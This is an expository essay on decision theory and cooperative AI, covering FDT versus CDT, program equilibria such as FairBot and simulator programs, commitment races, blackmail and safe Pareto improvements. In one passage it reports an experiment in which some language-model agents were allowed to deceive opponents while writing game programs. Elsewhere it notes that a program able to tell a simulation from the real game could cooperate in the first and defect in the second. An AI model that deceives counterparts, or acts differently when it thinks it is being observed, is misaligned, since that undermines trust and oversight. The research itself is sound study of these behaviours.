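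The exception can also protect her. Schwarz describes a person who is sure that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather have a miserable life than none. FDT therefore recommends having children, while the successor rule recommends against it because his father's decision came before any rewrite he could have made. A commenter on Schwarz's essay objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation reasons exactly alike. Schwarz replied that he never meant the match to be certain.

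### Would she adopt any rule that paid?

The usual answer assumes that other people respond only to what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a possible predictor who rewards people for following alphabetical decision theory and punishes everyone else. A CDT agent who expected to meet him after rewriting her decision rule would adopt the alphabetical rule, provided the reward was worth more than everything she would lose by choosing alphabetically, because CDT evaluates a rule only by its effects.

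Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that fairness is hard to define. A game could punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but that agent always loses and others may win. Schwarz thinks that causal decision theorists will call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

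An agent choosing a successor rule doesn't need to settle this argument. She is like an engineer who, as Schwarz puts it, wants to build an agent that does as well as possible over its lifetime. If someone punishes FDT agents, fairly or not, the engineer has to take that into account.

Schwarz gives a more pointed example, Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, but now a demon has tried to predict what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. The demon put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that she would two-box there, and nothing if it predicted that she would one-box. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is accurate, people who would two-box in the original problem get $1,001,000, and people who would one-box get $1,000.

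Suppose the agent is going to face one of the two problems, and let p be the probability that it is the original. With perfect predictors, her disposition in the original problem has these values:

| Her disposition in the original problem | If she faces the original | If she faces Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| To one-box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| To two-box | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

A disposition to one-box gains her 999,000 if she faces the original problem and loses her 1,000,000 if she faces Newcomb's Revenge. It is better when

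999,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 50.025 per cent. If she thinks the two problems are equally likely, a CDT agent should therefore write a rule that two-boxes in the original, even with predictors who will read her after the rewrite. The threshold also depends on how accurate the predictors are. If Newcomb's predictor is right 99 times in 100 but the demon only 60, the one-boxing disposition gains 979,000 in one problem and loses 200,000 in the other, so p needs to be only about 17 per cent.

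Schwarz thinks the two problems are equally far-fetched, and that nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world. A commenter on his post replied that we already know predictors who reward trustworthiness are common and demons who punish it are rare, because people constantly decide whether to trust each other with money or power based on character.

This is a good reply for cases like the hitchhiker's. Her driver has a selfish reason to prefer passengers who will pay, while Schwarz's demon gains nothing by giving a million dollars to two-boxers. The demon may have a few natural counterparts, such as a swindler who wants unscrupulous accomplices, but most people who need a partner have more use for an honest one.

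Schwarz answers, much as he does in his case for altruism, that people who care about integrity and about each other may not need a new decision rule to be trustworthy. If he is right, fewer of the commenter's everyday examples support FDT, but it doesn't follow that demons like his are common. A selfish agent among people looking for someone to trust still has a reason under CDT to write a rule that makes her keep her promises, as long as they judge her after she writes it.

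## What can agents achieve when they can read each other's programs?

An agent whose decision rule is a computer program can show it to the people she deals with, and they may be able to show her theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a reader, the other player had no reason of his own to reward a cooperator. If she can also read his program, she can give him a reason by writing a program that cooperates only if his does.

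*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two charitable funds each have a final $10,000 to allocate, and each uses an AI system whose code is public. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans its streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives the payoffs used so far, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

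### The author's choice and the program's choice

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move for its own player. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player would gain by changing only their own program. The model assumes that every program eventually outputs a move, and that the program a player shows is the one that acts for them.

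CDT can recommend that an agent submit a program that cooperates. The other agent's program will read hers, so her program is one of the causes of its output. If the other program will cooperate only with certain programs, she has a reason to submit one of them.

Suppose she instead submits a program that uses CDT to choose its move when it runs. The other program responds to its text, which is already fixed, so the CDT program's move can't affect that response, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. If two authors both submit such programs, both programs defect and each author gets 1. This happens even if the texts are identical, because one copy's move doesn't cause the other's.

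A CDT author should therefore submit a program that doesn't apply CDT to this move, just as she would write a successor rule that keeps some promises CDT would break. Submitting the program binds her in the same way as handing over the cash card. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this approach requires only the author to be rational and leaves open how the program should reason.

### Cooperating with exact copies

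The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. Two authors who submit this copy-checker get 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects and the author who switched gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching.

Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard did so in 1988, long before Tennenholtz. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee used the theory of computable functions. A later article, also called *Program equilibrium*, points out that Howard's program just printed "Same Program" or "Different Program". The difficult part was showing that a program could recognise itself, because a program that stored its own text would also have to store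 the stored copy, and so on. Programmers avoid this with a quine, a program that reconstructs its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language lets each program refer directly to its own file.

The copy-checker avoids the circularity that Holly Smith found in definitions of a conditional cooperator. It only compares texts, so it doesn't have to determine whether the other program is a conditional cooperator.

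A CDT author still needs some reason to expect a matching program. Suppose she assigns probability w to the other author submitting exactly the same copy-checker, and expects his program to always defect otherwise. Her copy-checker then earns 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w on average, while a program that always defects earns 1, so she does better with the copy-checker if there is any chance of a match. But program games don't guarantee cooperation, because if both authors submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching.

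The main weakness of copy-checkers is that tiny differences stop them from cooperating. In a podcast interview (Filan 2026, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of an extra space. Two programs would also defect against each other if they stated the same rule in a different order, one beginning with "if the programs are equal, cooperate" and the other with "if they are different, defect". The two charitable funds could hardly avoid such differences, because each fund's system may need code for its own causes.

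A programmer could give her program a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to think of them all in advance. Looser checks on the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which responds to what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that logicians can also use to express statements about programs.

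When two FairBots meet, each one's move seems to depend on the other's, as with Mintoff's two constrained maximizers, so it seems they could both cooperate or both defect. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that they cooperate. According to the theorem, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. This is surprising because the axioms can't prove that conditional for every statement P, though one might expect them to. They would have to prove that their own proofs are always reliable, which they can't do.

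Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The argument, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, then runs as follows:

1. By their code, FairBot 2 cooperates if A is provable, and FairBot 1 cooperates if B is provable.
2. So if A and B are both provable, A and B are both true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
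4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. The axioms prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem they also prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate.

The argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different axioms.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Oesterheld points out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same argument with the labels swapped shows that both will defect.

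A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues say that it can instead check only the proofs up to some length N, and that two such programs still cooperate if N is large enough. The harder problem is that it's difficult to prove anything about many programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do.

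If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which gets it 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, before it cooperates, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. This second proof may assume that the axioms are consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot couldn't rule out that a program like FairBot would prove something false and cooperate with a defector.

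LaVictoire and colleagues describe a case in which almost everyone would exploit an unconditional cooperator, though doing so may seem unkind. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, which might help it spread, but you know that it almost certainly won't. Formally, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet you have no reason to cooperate in return by infecting your friends.

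Cooperating with unconditional cooperators could also undermine cooperation in a population. Among FairBots, unconditional cooperators get 2 from everyone, just as FairBots do, so their numbers can drift upwards. If they made up more than half the population, a program that always defected would do better than FairBot. PrudentBots would prevent this drift, because unconditional cooperators get 0 against them.

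### Running the other program

A program could also run its opponent and copy the opponent's move. This works if one author publishes such a program and the other reads it before choosing his own, because the second author will get 2 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects. But if both authors submit such programs, each program runs the other without end.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability e without looking at its opponent. The rest of the time, it runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a probability e of ending the chain by cooperating, and every earlier run then copies that move, so both programs are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares his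 program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose one author submits a program that always defects. The simulator cooperates with it only with probability e, so the defector gets

3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

This is no more than 2 as long as e is at most 1/2. Programs that sometimes cooperate do no better than 2 either. If a program cooperates with probability x, the simulator cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)x, and the program's expected payoff is

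1 + 2(e + (1 − e)x) − x = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)x.

When e is below 1/2, this rises with x, so it is best to cooperate every time and get 2.

A smaller e makes the simulator harder to exploit but lengthens the chain of runs:

| e | Average number of runs in a chain when two simulators meet | What a constant defector gets from a simulator | What the simulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
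| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

The method also requires that a program can't detect whether it is running for real or being simulated by its opponent. If it could, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 3.

Because of this uncertainty, the earlier argument about being the predictor's simulation also applies to a program that runs CDT after others have read it. Against a simulator, the program runs once for real and, with probability 1 − e, once inside the simulator. CDT then recommends cooperating if e is below 1/2 on the thirding view, or below 1/3 on the halfing view. A copy-checker or a FairBot never runs its opponent, so this argument gives the CDT program no reason to cooperate with either.

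### Comparing the three programs

| | Copy-checker | FairBot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against an exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff against the same rule written differently | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff against a program that always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 − e |
| Payoff against a program that always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Main computing cost | Comparing two texts | Searching for a proof | Running other programs, 1/e runs on average against its own kind |

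The copy-checker takes the least compute to run and exploits unconditional cooperators, but it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. The simulator is easy to write and can handle a neural network that nobody can prove anything about, as long as it can run the network. However, it occasionally cooperates with a defector.

Two programmers don't have to use the same method for their programs to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot cooperates with the simulator. Suppose it is provable that the simulator cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, either without simulating FairBot or by copying FairBot's action. So if the simulator's cooperation is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

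PrudentBot needs a small change before it will cooperate with the simulator, because the simulator cooperates with constant defectors with probability e. PrudentBot has to accept a program that defects against constant defectors with probability at least 1 − e. With that change, Oesterheld finds that every pairing of FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulator is a cooperative equilibrium. The copy-checker cooperates with none of them.

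These results cover a few programs that researchers designed to cooperate. Oesterheld tells Filan that the idea of robustness behind this work remains informal. For example, it is unclear how severely a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time.

### More than two players

Simulation is harder with three players because each program has to respond to two others. If each run starts two more with probability 1 − e, it starts 2(1 − e) on average, so the process may never end when e is small. A program could avoid this by running just one of the others, chosen at random. But if player 2 defects in that simulation, the program can't determine whether player 2 is cheating or is punishing player 3 for cheating in an earlier simulation, and therefore which player to punish.

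Cooper and colleagues propose a new program that treats the game as if it had already been going on for a random number of rounds. It simulates what every player did in the earlier rounds and responds to that history. Each simulation covers fewer rounds than the one that started it, so the process ends. Many simulations are duplicates, and unless the programs store the results, the expected running time is infinite when at least two programs have an e below 1/2. Storing the results makes the expected running time finite, and it then grows only polynomially in 1/e, provided the rule for responding to the history is quick to compute.

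How well this works depends on whether the programs share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If any two hire a lawyer, all three get 9, so the other two can deter a defector by hiring the lawyer.

With shared random numbers, the pirates' programs can base their moves on the same simulated history, and cooperation by all three can be an equilibrium. Without shared random numbers, a pirate can arrange to defect with probability 3/4 so that each of the other two detects it at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. Often only one of them hires the lawyer, which has no effect on the defector. He expects more than 10.6 pieces, so he has a reason to stop cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared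 randomness, simulation can't support every outcome that text comparison can.

### Seeing only how similar you are

Companies may be unwilling to publish their code, but their agents may still be able to tell roughly how alike they are. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that an AI system could easily meet a near-copy of itself, such as one trained by the same method on similar data. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites 2023 work by Oesterheld and four colleagues on similarity-based cooperation between agents that can only partially observe each other.

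A simple example shows what such a measure has to achieve. Suppose each program sees only a similarity score and cooperates if the score is high enough. Let h be the probability that the score is high enough when both authors submit this program, and let f be the probability when one of them submits a constant defector. An author who submits the similarity program against another like it expects 1 + h, while one who submits the defector expects 1 + 2f. The similarity program is better when

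h > 2f.

If h is 0.9 and f is 0.3, it earns 1.9 and the defector earns 1.6. The same condition applied to Gauthier's constrained maximizers in a population made up entirely of them. They had to recognise each other more than twice as often as they were exploited.

Small departures from cooperation are harder to deter than constant defection. A program that defects 10 per cent of the time gains 0.1, and loses 2 each time its partner defects in response. To remove the gain, its partner has to become at least 5 percentage points less likely to cooperate. A score that compared the programs' texts could easily fail to produce this drop, because an author can turn a cooperative program into a defecting one by changing a single word. The score has to measure differences in how the programs decide.

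Even if a cooperative equilibrium exists, agents that learn by trial and error may not find it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which mutually transparent learning agents did not settle on cooperation. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, one common learning method produces behaviour closer to CDT's, while some others produce behaviour like EDT's. They hope that researchers will eventually build systems that can discover programs like the simulator on their own.

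### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can now write these programs in place of people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand strategies written in code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 per cent of the time after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

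This is better than strangers do at predicting each other after a conversation, but the task is different. Knowing how a program treats an unconditional cooperator isn't enough to predict how it will treat a program that might retaliate.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both sides submitted a new program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing, each side could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other while they played. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive wherever it helped.

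All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative agents, which were exploited, but only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. A simulation then used the average payoffs to model a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could take their opponents' coins, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

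The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models moved towards simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves. CDT can already recommend cooperation in a repeated game, so the experiment doesn't show that readable code made the agents cooperate. To test that, researchers could have models submit programs for a single round, where a program can respond only to the other program's code.

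## What happens when both sides of a bargain can commit?

Two agents who can read each other's programs can both gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each can promise to cooperate if the other does. But when they bargain over how to share something, the same abilities can leave both with nothing.

Suppose Alice and Bob each demand a share of 10. If their demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get 0. Alice publishes a program that demands 9 whatever Bob does. Bob follows CDT and reads the program before choosing, so he demands 1, because 1 is better than nothing. He would have been safer if he couldn't read it. He might then have demanded 5, which would have left Alice with 0, so she would have had less reason to write the program. But if Bob published his own program demanding 9 before he read hers, they both get 0.

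*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A CDT opponent defects whichever move she commits to, so she gains only by making her commitment depend on his, and then he gains too. In the division of 10, by contrast, her unconditional commitment gets her 4 more than an even split, all at his expense.

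Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of bargaining power in 1956 and 1960, and *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) traces the study of commitment devices back to him. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to get it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer if he only says he won't pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying, so CDT recommends refusing. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house then has to accept the buyer's price. But if the seller has already made a similar bet against taking less than $18,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred a sale at $17,000 to no sale.

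### Threats and warnings

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose I say that unless you do as I ask, I will do something that would be worse for you. This is a warning if doing it would not also be worse for me, and a threat if it would. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, but otherwise never does what he believes will be worse for him.

If everyone is transparent, others believe a threat-fulfiller's threats. When a joint project depends on his help, he can threaten to withdraw unless he gets the largest share, and people who never act against their own interests will give it to him. Demanding 9 out of 10 is a threat of this kind. In Parfit's worst case, threat-fulfillers enslave others by threatening to destroy everyone, including themselves.

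Parfit's remedy was to become a threat-ignorer, like the woman on the desert island. Once the man with the bomb could see that she wouldn't give in, he had no reason to threaten her. Parfit thought that if everyone were transparent, each person would probably do best to be a trustworthy threat-ignorer, someone who keeps her promises and never gives in to threats. There is some risk, because a person may forget that a threat won't work and make it anyway, as the man with the bomb did over a coconut.

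Becoming a threat-ignorer also works only if the victim does it before the threatener commits. Parfit remarks that the man with the bomb was foolish not to have threatened in advance to ignore any such change in his victim. If he had, the change would no longer have freed her.

### When should you pay a blackmailer?

Schwarz discusses an ordinary threat in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion and considers asking him for hush money. If he refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too, and both suffer. Stormy knows that paying is better for Donald than exposure, so she has a reason to blackmail him.

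Suppose exposure would cost Donald $100,000 and Stormy would ask for $20,000. She blackmails only people she expects to pay, and she judges them correctly with probability a. If Donald is disposed to pay, he loses 20,000a on average. If he is disposed to refuse, he loses 100,000(1 − a), because she sometimes misjudges him. It is better to be disposed to refuse when a is above 5/6. The threshold depends on how much she asks for:

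| Stormy's demand | Accuracy above which it is better to be disposed to refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0.99999 |
| $20,000 | 0.83 |
| $90,000 | 0.53 |

If the demand is tiny, a reputation for refusing is hardly worth the risk. But a blackmailer who knows Donald would pay up to $100,000 has little reason to ask for $1.

Being known to refuse helps only if the blackmailer cares whether the threat will work. If Stormy blackmails everyone without trying to judge who will refuse, a disposition to refuse just costs Donald another $80,000. If she could sell the story to a newspaper without harming herself, she would be giving him a warning in Parfit's sense, and would sell it if he refused.

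Once Stormy has made her demand, CDT recommends that Donald pay, just as it recommended that the trader pay once the virus was out. Schwarz considers a stark case in which the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, since not being blackmailed is no longer an option. But he admits that neither CDT's defenders nor FDT's can prove their case from neutral premises.

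CDT may also recommend refusing if other blackmailers are watching, because refusing then works as a signal, like cooperation in a repeated game. Suppose paying now would lead n more people to demand $20,000 each, and refusing would deter them all. Donald then loses $20,000(1 + n) by paying and $100,000 by refusing, so he should refuse if n is more than 4.

A CDT agent who expects blackmail should therefore make himself someone who refuses, by binding himself or by acquiring a vengeful streak, provided the blackmailer hasn't read him yet. (The Retro Blackmail case showed what happens when she already has.)

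### Gauthier's test for threats and assurances

Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on any disposition that was worth acquiring. This implies that it is rational to carry out a failed threat that was worth making, even when doing so would be disastrous. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he avoided this implication by proposing, roughly, that it is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent can still expect to do better by doing so than she would have done if she had never adopted it.

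The hitchhiker's promise can be compared with a failed threat. In the division of 10, a woman threatens to walk away unless she gets 9. The other person ignores the threat and insists on 5, which is what each would have got without it.

| | She carries it out | She abandons it | She never made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker's assurance that she will pay | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Failed threat to walk away | 0 | 5 | 5 |

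Gauthier's test compares the first column with the last. The hitchhiker should pay, because even after paying she is far better off than if she had never given her assurance. The woman who made the threat should drop it, because walking away would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. CDT compares the first two columns, so it also recommends dropping the threat, but it recommends that the hitchhiker break her promise.

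Assurances and threats differ in when the benefit arrives. An assurance gets the agent help, and what she gains from it covers the loss from keeping her word. A threat benefits her only if she doesn't have to carry it out. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out adds a further loss. So transparent people who accept the test can still make believable promises, but they can't make believable threats if carrying them out would leave them worse off.

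That would be a pleasant world, but it is hard to see why success should favour Gauthier's test over a more ruthless one. If threatening to walk away works nine times out of ten, a person who always carries out the threat when it fails averages 8.1, compared with 5 for someone who never makes it. The threat is worth making in advance, but Gauthier's test rejects it because the plan must also look good when the time comes to carry it out. The test also does not answer the causal decision theorist's objection that the hitchhiker has already been rescued by the time she has to pay.

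The test can excuse broken promises too. Suppose a farmer promises to help with her neighbour's harvest next week if he helps with hers today, and a storm then destroys everything he helped her bring in. Keeping the promise would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so the test doesn't require her to keep it. A neighbour who foresees this may want her to help him first.

### The commitment race

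If a demand of 9 works only on someone who hasn't yet made a commitment, each person has a reason to hurry. Suppose each can either commit to 9 at once or wait to see what the other does. If both wait, they split the money evenly. If only one waits, that person sees the other's commitment and gives in. Her payoffs come first:

| | He waits | He commits to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
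| She commits to 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Let q be her probability that he commits. Committing is worth 9(1 − q) to her and waiting is worth 5(1 − q) + q, so under CDT she should commit if q is below 0.8. If each commits with probability 0.8, neither has a reason to change, but both commit 64 per cent of the time and each averages only 1.8.

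Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, thinks that consequentialists are at risk here. By consequentialists he means agents who don't care about historical facts, such as whether someone's malice produced the options they now face. A CDT agent who cares only about her payoff is one, because she accepts 1 however unfairly the other player got into a position to demand 9. Kokotajlo argues that such agents want to commit as soon as possible, and that the results can be disastrous if they commit too soon.

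The race to commit favours ignorance, because someone who studies the other side first may learn that it has already committed, and give in. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

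The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent could resist another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. In April 2025 its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The essay now claims only that if both sides join the race and their demands overlap slightly, its method can keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

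Less rigid commitments can keep a small overlap from leaving both sides with nothing. Suppose she thinks 5 is a fair share for her, he thinks 5.5 is a fair share for him, and each commits to demanding that amount. Their demands add up to 10.5, more than the 10 available, so both get 0. She could instead commit to accepting his demand with probability 0.9. He would then average 4.95, slightly less than the 5 he could have had by agreeing to an even split, so he would have no reason to ask for more than 5. She would average 4.05. If he demanded 9, she would have to accept with a probability below 5/9 to make the demand unprofitable. Under CDT, she would accept every time once he had made his demand, so she has to bind herself to this policy beforehand. The policy protects her only if he takes it into account before he commits.

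Another idea is a compulsory waiting period before commitments become binding. When it ends, each side confirms or withdraws its commitment, and this decision can depend on what others have decided. The wait gives the sides a chance to notice incompatible commitments before they take effect, but it could also start a new race over the final decisions.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

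Perhaps the trouble is that these commitments are too crude. Kalai and colleagues let two players make conditional commitments of any kind and proved a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

The result applies to every two-player game in which each player has finitely many strategies. Each such game has a single set of commitment devices with which any pair of average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating is the outcome of some equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the amount that the other can't prevent her from getting. The devices are voluntary, so either player may ignore them and play the original game.

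Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the other player's move, much as a copy-checking program responds to the other program's text.

In this construction, each player submits a plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback strategy. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the result as a shared random draw to decide what both players do. Neither player can bias the draw, because the other's number is random. If the plans differ, each player plays her fallback strategy, which holds the other player to the lowest payoff any strategy can force on her.

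In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore one of the equilibria, but so is a plan under which both players cooperate half the time and only the first player defects the other half. The first player then averages 2.5 and the second averages 1. So players who can make conditional commitments may still have something to bargain over.

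The theorem doesn't narrow down how two people will divide 10. Either person can hold the other to 0 by demanding everything, so every split is an equilibrium, as is wasting the whole amount. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two would probably choose the same contract if they could talk first.

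That seems too optimistic when the contracts favour different people. In another of their examples, two parents dispute custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. They can sign a contract under which each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and one parent gets custody if the numbers match and the other if they don't. A parent who chooses her number at random is sure of an average of 2.5. But she could refuse to sign anything except a contract that gives her custody, and if the other parent expects this, he does best to sign it.

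### Making failure less costly

People can sometimes improve a bargain without first settling who should get what. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play. But some changes to a game, called safe Pareto improvements, leave nobody worse off however the original game would have turned out, and leave at least one person better off in some cases.

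Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider people who send representatives to play for them. The people may not know how their representatives would play, but they can jointly change the instructions by ruling out some strategies and telling the representatives to value outcomes in ways that differ from the people's own values. In the opening example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert and fear a war if both insist on annexing it.

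*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes an agreement that would suit such a dispute. If the two sides would have gone to war, they instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory is its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 10, fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 3, and one side would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 3 to that side and 1 to the other, while the lottery is worth 6 and 4.

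People may bargain harder, though, if they know that failure will do them little harm. Suppose the two people in the race agree that if they both commit to 9, each will get 1.5 instead of 0. Committing is then worth 9(1 − q) + 1.5q, which is more than waiting is worth at every value of q. Both therefore commit every time and get 1.5 each, less than the 1.8 they averaged without the agreement.

Now suppose they send representatives with instructions to bargain as if a collision were still worth 0. The representatives commit with probability 0.8, as before, so they still collide 64 per cent of the time. But each collision is now worth 1.5 to the people they represent, whose average payoff is 1.8 + 0.64 × 1.5 = 2.76. This works only if each side can check that the other's representative has these instructions.

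A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An agent designs its successor to care about something new, such as the safety of a worthless painting, slightly more than about the agent's real goal. Blackmailers then threaten the painting, and the successor concedes as much as it would have without the new goal. If a threat fails and the blackmailer carries it out, the agent loses only the painting.

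### Games with the same structure

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, replace the original game with a "token game". The players make moves that have no effect in themselves, after committing to do certain things depending on the result. In their main example, the original game is this version of Chicken, with the first player's payoffs first:

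| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player never has a reason to concede, because swerving is always better for him. Without that option, the players face an ordinary game of Chicken. But the total payoff is highest when he concedes, and if the players can pay each other, they can use this. They agree to play a token game in which each payoff is half the original one plus 2.5:

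| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Token Dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Token Swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If she chooses Token Dare and he chooses Token Swerve, for instance, he concedes in the real game and she gives him 3 of her 8. Every outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces. Halving the payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles a player prefers, so an agent who would have dared in the original game has the same reason to dare in this one.

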